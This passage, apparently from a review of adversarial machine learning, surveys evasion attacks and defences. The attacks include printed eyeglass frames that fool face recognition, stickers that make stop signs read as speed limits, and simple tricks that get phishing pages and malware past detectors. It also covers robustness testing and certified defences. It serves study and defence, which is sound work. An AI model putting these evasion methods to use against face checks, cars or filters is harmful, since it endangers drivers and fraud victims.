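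| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation with minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| 10 people | B | 97.2 | Wearer C | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 people | C | 80.0 | Clive Owen | 16.1 | 0 |
| 143 people | A | 100 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| 143 people | B | 100 | Colin Powell | 16.2 | 0 |
| 143 people | C | 100 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

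Averaged over the six rows, dodging worked on 96 per cent of images and impersonation on 68 per cent. Four of the six impersonations worked on at least 87 per cent of images, but the other two worked on only about 16 per cent. Sharif's group suspect that some people are particularly hard for certain others to impersonate. In a digital test on a network that knew 2,622 celebrities, dodging always worked and impersonation worked in 91.7 per cent of attempts. The group suggest that other people's classes sometimes lie between the attacker's and the target's.

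An attacker who succeeds one time in six could still get through a door if the system allows unlimited attempts. Requiring a minimum confidence stopped both of the weaker impersonations and lowered the average success rate for all six to 54 per cent. It would not help against dodging, because an attacker whose face is rejected has still avoided being recognised.

The experiment was small, and its conditions favoured the attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression. Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network with the standard frames and needed larger ones, which covered 10 per cent of the image instead of about 6. The group think this was because he was the only person in that network's training images who wore glasses. Vassilev and colleagues write that image changes have caused people wearing glasses to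 be misidentified "in high-security settings", which is an overstatement if they mean this experiment.

Sharif's group also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without seeing its parameters. They trained it on the same ten people and then altered only image files. Glasses in random colours were enough for dodging on several images, so the group concentrated on impersonation. All four impersonations they tried succeeded in each of three runs, with an average of 25 to 134 queries. Targeted attacks on photographs often need thousands, but here the service returned scores for its top three answers, only ten people were possible, and the glasses didn't have to be invisible.

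A face can also escape recognition if the system never detects it. In a separate digital test, the group hid 19 of 20 faces from a widely used face detector, and all 20 after adding accessories such as a wig or a winter hat. Hiding from the detector helps someone avoid surveillance without getting another person blamed, but it does not allow impersonation.

### Stop signs that become speed limits

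Eykholt and colleagues tried to make classifiers label a stop sign as a particular speed limit, a targeted goal, although any misclassification of a stop sign could endanger a driver. They trained one classifier on 17 common American signs, where the target was "speed limit 45", and another mainly on German signs, where the target was "speed limit 80". Both attacks were white-box.

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away. They also altered two household objects and tested them on Inception v3. They published the predicted class for each position, so readers can count how often the attack produced the chosen class and how often it produced any wrong class.

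| Object and alteration | Target | Gave the target | Gave any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster, American classifier | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like stickers, American classifier | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers, American classifier | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers, German classifier | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
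| Right-turn sign, full poster, American classifier | Stop | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Microwave, sticker | Phone | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Coffee mug, sticker | Cash machine | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The attacks forced the chosen class nearly as often as any wrong class on stop signs, but the gap was larger for the right-turn sign and the mug. The classifier sometimes labeled the right-turn sign "yield" or "added lane". Eykholt's group attributes most of these errors to warning signs looking alike.

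In the drive-by tests, they filmed stop signs from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The American classifier output the target class for all frames of the sign with the poster and 84.8 per cent of frames of the sign with the abstract stickers. The German classifier output its target class for 87.5 per cent of frames of the sign with the stickers. In its baseline test, the American classifier never misclassified an unaltered stop sign.

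These figures depended on a person cropping each image around the sign. When the group cropped the images partly at random, the abstract stickers produced the target class for 70 per cent of images on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. They produced any wrong class for 90 and 100 per cent, respectively. Less careful cropping seems to harm the targeted attack much more than the untargeted one. But the group give no comparable result for an unaltered sign, so some of the untargeted errors may come from the cropping itself.

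A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time, as the title of *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states. Eykholt's group replied that they had studied only classifiers, and that an improved version of their method could also fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, reporting that altered signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

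### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024 to see whether such results apply to cars in general. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one from Eykholt's group, and prepared each on two surrogate models. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize 25 mph speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate.

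Only two combinations (6.7 per cent) worked. Both made the same car miss a stop sign, each in all three of its trials, and one used Eykholt's method. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

An attack succeeded in these tests if the car failed to display the correct sign when the driver needed it. This criterion is untargeted, since displaying a stop sign as a speed limit would also have met it. So most attacks failed even at the easier goal. But Wang's group designed their stickers to hide signs, so the tests don't measure how often an attacker could make a car display a chosen speed limit.

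The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent, but comparing that with Wang and colleagues' 6.7 per cent isn't quite fair. Earlier work usually counted individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues judged each drive towards the sign as a whole. They also had to rebuild the attacks because the original code wasn't public, and they drove at only 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park. Their claim that the results apply to at least a third of American sign-recognition systems is too strong, because they count every car sold by five brands but tested one model from each of four brands.

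Frame counts mislead partly because many cars store a sign once they detect it. Wang's group showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If each attack works at half of these moments, only the second achieves its goal.

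This changes the meaning of Eykholt's drive-by results. Suppose a car checks a stop sign ten times, the attack works on 84.8 per cent of checks, and the checks are independent. The chance that the car never detects the stop sign is 0.848¹⁰, or about 19 per cent, but the car is almost certain to detect the false speed limit at least once. It might therefore store both signs. As with the model that answered "a monkey and a hen", when a system can give two answers, it may be easier to add the attacker's chosen answer than to remove the correct one. Wang's group didn't test this on the cars, since all 30 combinations were attempts to hide a sign.

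Storage also doesn't explain all of the failed attacks. All six attacks failed on the one car that didn't store signs, while the car that was fooled by two attacks did store them. Wang's group call storage only a potential major factor. Differences between the cars' recognition models and the surrogates probably matter too.

### Filters and content that still has to work

The sender of spam, malware or a phishing page wants the classifier to label it "harmless". If the classifier has only two classes, forcing that label is the same as forcing any wrong one. These attacks are difficult because the harmful content must still work after the attacker changes it.

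A detector usually converts a file, message or web page into a list of features, and an attack on that list may produce a combination that no real input can have. Suppose a network monitor records 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. A gradient attack might lower only the average to 400, but no real traffic has those three values. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, accepts gradient attacks on features only if the attacker can make the same changes in a real sample. The altered malware must still run and do its damage, which is why the early attacks on PDF detectors only added material.

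Phishing pages have to deceive people as well as the filter, so their appearance matters. *Raze to the ground* (2023) describes changes to a page's code that preserve its malicious function and its appearance. With just 30 queries per attack, these changes severely reduced the performance of the best research detectors.

Real filters also consist of more than one model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a spam detector at Facebook with four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block attacks that arrive in large numbers, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. An attacker has to pass every layer and may not get an immediate answer or even know that a model was involved.

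### What phishing attackers did

Apruzzese's group studied what attackers do in practice by examining pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that the group found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. But the group's own conference slides give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

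The 100 pages don't show how common evasion is. According to the slides, the vast majority of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the group looked closely at only a small subset of the rest. But the study shows that attackers could trouble a modern detector with tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues say have been known for decades.

The sample is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because it contained only pages close to the decision boundary, which the detector had marked as uncertain. It would have missed a well-optimised page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese's group also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by gradient-based adversarial examples, but a successful attack may go unnoticed or unreported. In their slides, the group answers the question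 of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their economic argument is more persuasive. An attacker who can get a phishing page past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to use anything more elaborate. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, the time spent may matter more than the number of queries, the usual measure in research papers.

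The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of experiments and arguments, not new incidents. Vassilev and colleagues list successful attacks on several commercial products, including Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, but classify them as researchers' demonstrations that didn't lead to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) had already objected that academics had staged many supposedly real-world cases without a clear idea of who would want to carry out such attacks.

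*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still finds no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade a network monitor, but it cites Apruzzese's study for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges the objection but suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, gradient attacks in the laboratory can still reveal weaknesses that real attackers could find more slowly.

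### Masks, wigs and identity checks

The largest reported number of attempts comes from ID.me, a service that several American states used to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented photographs or videos of someone else. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, and it excludes any that the service failed to notice.

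In a later case, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had got fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud, and had worn wigs to evade face recognition.

Vassilev's group counts all of this as evasion, which is reasonable in the broad sense because the offenders gave misleading inputs to a finished system and did not change its parameters. Most of them presumably had a targeted goal, since passing as a random stranger would not have given them access to a particular person's benefits.

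Evasion in the strict sense requires a model to give a wrong answer. If someone holds up a photograph of the victim and a face-recognition model identifies the victim, the model is right. The mistake is to assume that the victim is present. A separate liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. If a liveness model accepts the photograph, it has made an error, so the attack evades that model but not the face-recognition model. The same is true of a realistic mask of the victim.

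The wigs are harder to classify without knowing what the licences showed. If the licences carried photographs of the man himself in a wig, the face check correctly found a match, and the failure was in accepting a forged document. If the wigs also kept the system from detecting that one man had opened several accounts, they were also a dodging attack. If the wigs made the system match him to a genuine photograph of someone else, they were evasion by impersonation, much like the printed eyeglass frames but without any optimisation.

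## Testing and defending a classifier against each goal

A classifier can resist one goal and fail against the other, so a tester has to measure the two separately. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the classifier still gets right after an attacker alters each one within the perturbation budget. The targeted success rate is the share for which the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class. The two rates needn't add up to 100 per cent, because a targeted attack can also produce a wrong class other than the chosen one.

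### One model, two success rates

Suppose a tester attacks the same 100 images twice with the same budget, once accepting any wrong class and once with a random target for each image. These counts are invented:

| Classifier's answer | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 20 | 55 |
| Target class | no target | 10 |
| Another wrong class | 80 | 35 |

The model looks weak on the first measure, with a robust accuracy of 20 per cent, and strong on the second, since the attacker reached the target only 10 per cent of the time. The 55 in the last column is a third measure, accuracy under targeted attack. It resembles robust accuracy but is much higher because this attacker was trying to force one particular class rather than any error.

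All these figures also depend on how well the attacker searches for a change that works. If the attack misses one, the model looks more robust than it is, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and the measured success rate is a lower bound.

### How the choice of target changes the result

Imagine a ten-class model for which the attacker can always force the three highest-scoring wrong classes and never the other six. The tester's choice of target then decides the result:

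| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One random wrong class per image | about 33% |
| The least likely class | 0% |
| Every wrong class in turn, averaged | 33% |
| Every wrong class in turn, counting an image if any target works | 100% |
| Every wrong class in turn, counting an image only if all targets work | 0% |

The fourth row is the same as the untargeted success rate. Testing the least likely class is repeatable and usually hard for the attacker, but it reveals little about the errors that are easiest to cause. A random target falls between these extremes. On ImageNet, where about 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, it also mostly avoids the trivial case of turning one breed into another.

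### The case of adversarial logit pairing

The defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) shows how much can depend on these choices. It trains a network on ordinary images and altered copies of them, and adds a penalty whenever the logits of an image and its copy differ. In the earlier example, an attack changed a dog's logits from (2, 1, −1) to (0.9, 1.1, −0.5). The squared differences add up to 1.21 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 1.47. The training algorithm multiplies this number by a chosen weight, adds it to the usual loss, and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

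Under targeted white-box attack on ImageNet, the network correctly classified 27.9 per cent of images, compared with 3.9 per cent for adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5 per cent for the best earlier defence. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks on the recommendation of Athalye and colleagues, who considered untargeted attacks on ImageNet less meaningful because they may only confuse similar dog breeds.

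A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models Kannan's group had released.

| | Kannan's group | Engstrom's group |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | Released ResNet models |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box |
| L∞ budget | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Attack steps | At most 10 | Up to 1,000 |
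| Targets | Random or least likely | Random |
| Correct answers under targeted attack | 27.9% | 0.6% |

The classifier gave the target class for 98.6 per cent of images and another wrong class for about 0.8 per cent. When the attack aimed for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. Engstrom's group plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defence sometimes made the loss bumpier, so an attack needed more steps to succeed. Against an attack with enough steps, the defended network was no more robust at this budget than an ordinary one.

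Kannan's group accepted the result in private correspondence but said that their figures came from different models, which they hadn't released, so nobody has shown that the 27.9 per cent figure was wrong for those models. But an evaluation with at most 10 steps is poor evidence for a defence that, in the released models, mainly slowed attacks.

Engstrom's group also objected to the choice of goal. Forcing a chosen class is the more impressive result for an attack, so it is a sensible test of a new one. For a defence, withstanding untargeted attacks is the more impressive result, because a model that withstands only targeted attacks may still make many other errors. The group read Athalye's recommendation as advice for judging attacks, and Athalye was one of its three members, which gives that reading some weight. The worry about dog breeds remains fair, but a tester can address it by reporting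 both targeted and untargeted success rates.

### Finding any error by trying each wrong class

Targeted attacks are also useful for measuring robust accuracy, because a direct untargeted attack pushes the input towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class may be unreachable within the allowed perturbation.

Suppose an image of a dog has a single adjustable number δ between −1 and 1. The logit of "cat" minus that of "dog" is −1 + 0.5δ, and the logit of "horse" minus that of "dog" is −1 − 1.5δ. If the direct attack starts at a positive δ, "cat" is the highest-scoring wrong class, so the attack increases δ, but "cat" is still 0.5 below "dog" at δ = 1. If it starts at a negative δ, "horse" is the highest-scoring wrong class, so the attack decreases δ, and "horse" is 0.5 above "dog" at δ = −1. With a random start, the direct attack therefore succeeds half the time, and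 at least one of two attempts succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An attacker who targets "cat" in one attempt and "horse" in the other always succeeds.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) used an example of this kind in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* to motivate their MultiTargeted attack. The attack runs projected gradient descent once for each wrong class t, raising z_t − z_y each time, and counts any wrong answer as a success. They proved that it always finds the best change if the model is linear and the permitted changes form a convex set. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear, so gradient steps can't get stuck, and the largest maximum across the runs is the largest margin any wrong class can reach.

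In a million trials with random three-class linear models, a direct attack with two attempts found an error in 96.16 per cent of the cases where one existed. The rate fell to 92.39 per cent when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Attacks can reach few wrong classes on a good classifier, so a direct attack tends to overstate robustness most for good classifiers.

The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues say one can construct networks on which the direct attack does better. In their tests, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Madry's group to 44.03 per cent, the lowest on that model's public leaderboard. On the group's MNIST model, a carefully tuned direct attack was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21 per cent compared with 88.36 per cent for MultiTargeted.

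Targeting every wrong class takes 999 runs when there are 1,000 classes, so Gowal's group suggest targeting only those with the highest scores.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared several losses and found none reliable enough on its own. Switching between cross-entropy and another loss during a single attack lowered measured robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the second loss.

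*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one with cross-entropy loss and one with a loss called DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly changes square patches of the image and needs only the model's scores.

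The DLR loss divides the margin of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits 2, 1 and −1, the ratio is 1/3, and it stays 1/3 if a defender multiplies all the logits by 100. An attack that uses this loss therefore still has a gradient when the logits are inflated, as they are in defensive distillation.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on 50 out of 100 images, and 40 of those images are the same, together they succeed on 60. In the standard version, the DLR attack and FAB are targeted and run once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but on ImageNet it leaves out 990.

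RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended models. A copy of the leaderboard from late 2020 labels its results "untargeted", so the targeted runs inside AutoAttack are used only to find errors of any kind. It lists a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent for the CIFAR-10 model from Madry's group, within 0.01 percentage points of what Gowal's group had found by a different method. Such close agreement suggests that both methods found nearly all the errors that gradient attacks can find on that model.

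The best CIFAR-10 model in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders as of July 2026:

| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

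The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records have stood for about two years. The lack of newer records may be due to fewer submissions as much as to a lack of progress. The ImageNet budget is a quarter of the one in the logit-pairing papers, so the 62.12 per cent isn't comparable with their figures. RobustBench doesn't rank models by targeted success rate, and robust accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate that rate.

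### Adversarial training

Evasion doesn't change the classifier's parameters, so a defender can't stop it by restoring them. The defender must train different parameters, filter the inputs, or change the rule that turns scores into an answer.

Adversarial training takes the first route. It chooses the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y)],

where the average runs over the training examples and x′ over all inputs within the budget of x. In practice, the training program repeats two steps. It runs projected gradient descent on each image with the current θ to find a damaging x′, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on x′ with the correct label y.

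The targeted version changes only the inner step. For each image, the program picks a wrong class t and searches for the x′ that minimises L(θ, x′, t). The outer step still trains the model on the correct label y. Kannan's group trained their ImageNet models this way, and Engstrom's group criticised the method because the inner step no longer searches for the input that most increases the loss on y.

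The earlier two-number dog example shows the difference. With a budget of 0.3, the untargeted FGSM step gives "dog" a logit of 1.4 and "cat" 1.6, so the model misclassifies the input, and its loss for "dog" is about 0.83. The targeted step towards "horse" gives "dog" 1.4, "cat" 1 and "horse" −0.1. The model is still right, and its loss is only about 0.64. Training on this second input does less to correct the weakness near "cat". Targeted training with many random targets covers many directions, but much of that training is on classes the attacker couldn't reach anyway.

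Zhang and colleagues depart from the worst case in another way, by drawing several altered copies of an image and giving less weight to those with the highest loss. If two copies have losses of 0.5 and 2.5 and the scaling constant is 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The method is meant to raise the chance that a random small change leaves the answer correct, and it consistently did so in their experiments. It protects against accidents better than against attackers, who need only one change that works.

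### Label leaking

Adversarial training can go wrong when it creates altered images in a single step, as FGSM does. FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of the change, so the change can reveal the label. If the step for dogs usually brightens a certain group of pixels and the step for cats usually darkens it, the network can learn to identify the label from those pixels.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described this effect in 2016 and called it label leaking. When it occurs, the network is more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. A competent attacker could never cause that, because they can always leave the image unaltered.

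One remedy is to compute the attack without the correct label, by taking either a targeted step towards the least likely class or an untargeted step away from the class the network currently predicts. Attacks with many steps also leak the label less, because their changes are harder to predict from it. A targeted inner step therefore has an advantage in one-step training, which takes little compute, even though it approximates the min-max problem less well.

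### What adversarial training costs

Each attack step needs its own gradient calculation, so training with a ten-step attack, for example, takes roughly ten times as long. Training on ImageNet took Kannan's group about six days on 53 machines with one graphics card each.

The defended model also makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, models defended under the L2 budget were on average 4.0 points less accurate, and those defended under the L∞ budget 7.9 points. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The ordinary models' accuracies come from published papers and public model collections, not from a common test, and the L2 average covers only 9 defended models and the CIFAR-100 average only 10.

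Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but the accuracy of such models typically falls to about 0 per cent under AutoAttack. The most robust model is correct on 93.6 per cent of unaltered images and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. If every error is equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of all inputs. If an error caused by an attacker is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls below 0.1 per cent.

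### Certificates from randomised smoothing

AutoAttack's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under all four of its attacks, but a better attack might still succeed on some of them. A certificate proves that no change to an input within a certain distance can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate by changing the decision rule. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class.

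Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class A, and p_t the probability that it gets another class t. Moving the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the regions of A and t are separated by flat boundaries at right angles to the shift. Then p_A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and p_t can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Class t therefore can't overtake A within the L2 distance

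R_t = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)).

Suppose σ is 0.25, and 80 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph are classified as "dog", 15 per cent as "cat", 1 per cent as "horse" and the remaining 4 per cent as other classes. The formula gives a distance of 0.23 for "cat" and 0.40 for "horse". Because "cat" is the most common wrong class, the distance of 0.23 holds for every wrong class. An owner who is worried only about the answer "horse" can rely on the longer distance of 0.40.

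The system has to estimate the probabilities from samples because it can't compute them exactly. If all of 100 noisy copies are classified as "dog", the owner can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.933. Even if all the remaining probability belonged to one wrong class, this would certify a distance of 1.5σ. If all of 100,000 copies are classified as "dog", the distance rises to 3.8σ, so a thousand times the computation increases the distance only about two and a half times. A larger σ also increases the distance, but makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

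Kannan's group wrote in 2018 that certified defences guaranteed much less robustness than adversarial training appeared to give. The certificate above also covers only changes with a small L2 norm, so it doesn't apply to most stickers and eyeglass frames.

### Protecting chosen pairs of classes

An owner can also train a model to resist the most harmful errors, an approach Xiao Zhang and David Evans proposed in 2019 and called cost-sensitive robustness. The owner gives each pair of source and target classes a weight that reflects how harmful that error would be. Training then uses a bound on how far any permitted change could raise the target's score above the source's, and multiplies each pair's contribution by its weight. Training ignores pairs with a weight of zero, so the model doesn't lose accuracy to prevent harmless errors.

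Suppose an attacker can make model A classify 20 out of 100 stop signs as speed limit signs and another 20 as yield signs. On model B, the attacker can make 5 look like speed limit signs and another 50 like yield signs. Model A has the higher robust accuracy, 60 per cent compared with 45. But if each false speed limit sign does 10 units of damage and each false yield sign does 1, the attacker causes 220 units of damage on A and only 100 on B.

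Zhang and Evans tested their method on simple MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and reported substantially lower cost-weighted error at about the same ordinary accuracy. The method defends against particular targeted attacks, and its protection depends on how well the owner guesses which errors an attacker will want.

### Filtering and rejecting inputs

A defender can also clean up the inputs instead of changing the classifier, for example by blurring or compressing each image. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, compared several such filters on altered CIFAR-10 images. Blurring recovered the correct class for 27 to 32 per cent of them, depending on the attack, and JPEG compression for 0 to 40 per cent. Filters also distort unaltered images, which lowers accuracy.

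Miller, Wang and Kesidis argue in *When Not to Classify* (2017) that a system should often detect an altered input and refuse to classify it. If an attacker intercepts an honest user's image on its way to the classifier, the user still wants the right answer, but if the attacker supplied the image, a correct answer helps nobody except perhaps the attacker. Their detector compares how typical the network's internal values are of the class the network chose with how typical they are of the class the image may have come from.

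Miller and colleagues suggest that a car that detects a tampered road sign should pull over and wait for instructions. Morimoto and colleagues object that stopping can be as dangerous as ignoring a stop sign, since the tampered sign may have been a speed limit sign.

### Correcting a detected input

If rejection isn't acceptable, the system has to work out what the altered input originally was. Morimoto's group do this by attacking the detected input again. Their method pushes it away from the class the network currently gives it until the class changes, then takes the new class as correct. This relies on the fact that most attacks stop just beyond a decision boundary, so a tiny push usually sends the input back across it.

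After untargeted attacks, the method recovered the correct class in at least 91 per cent of cases for every combination of three image collections, seven attacks and three ways of pushing. Targeted examples were harder to correct, and the less likely the target class was before the attack, the harder they were. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images corrected when the second attack was FGSM, with columns for the target's rank among the classes before the first attack, counting the correct class as first.

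| Original attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.7 | 95.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| Saliency map | 99.7 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 85.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| HopSkipJump (labels only) | 72.8 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| FGSM | 91.7 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 15.6 |

The method can fail in two ways. First, a third class may lie between the target and the correct class, so that the push ends there. In the earlier example with scores x₁, x₂ and −x₁, an attacker who moves a class 1 input to (−0.1, 0) reaches class 3. The nearest boundary from that point leads to class 2, so the method would return class 2 instead of the correct class 1. Second, the target and the correct class may be neighbours, but the push goes in the wrong direction.

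How hard an attack is to undo depends on the size of the change as well as the goal. For fifth-ranked targets, FGSM moved the average image about 70 times as far as the iterative method did, and it was by far the hardest attack to undo. If an attacker deliberately pushed an image deep into the target's region, that would probably be hard to undo too. The experiments stopped at the fifth rank, and a random ImageNet target usually ranks far lower.

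The method changes the answer for every input it receives, so it relies on a separate detector to pick out the altered ones. Suppose attackers alter 10 of 10,000 images, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. The system would correct at most 9 or 10 altered images and change the answers for about 100 unaltered ones, most of which the classifier had labelled correctly.
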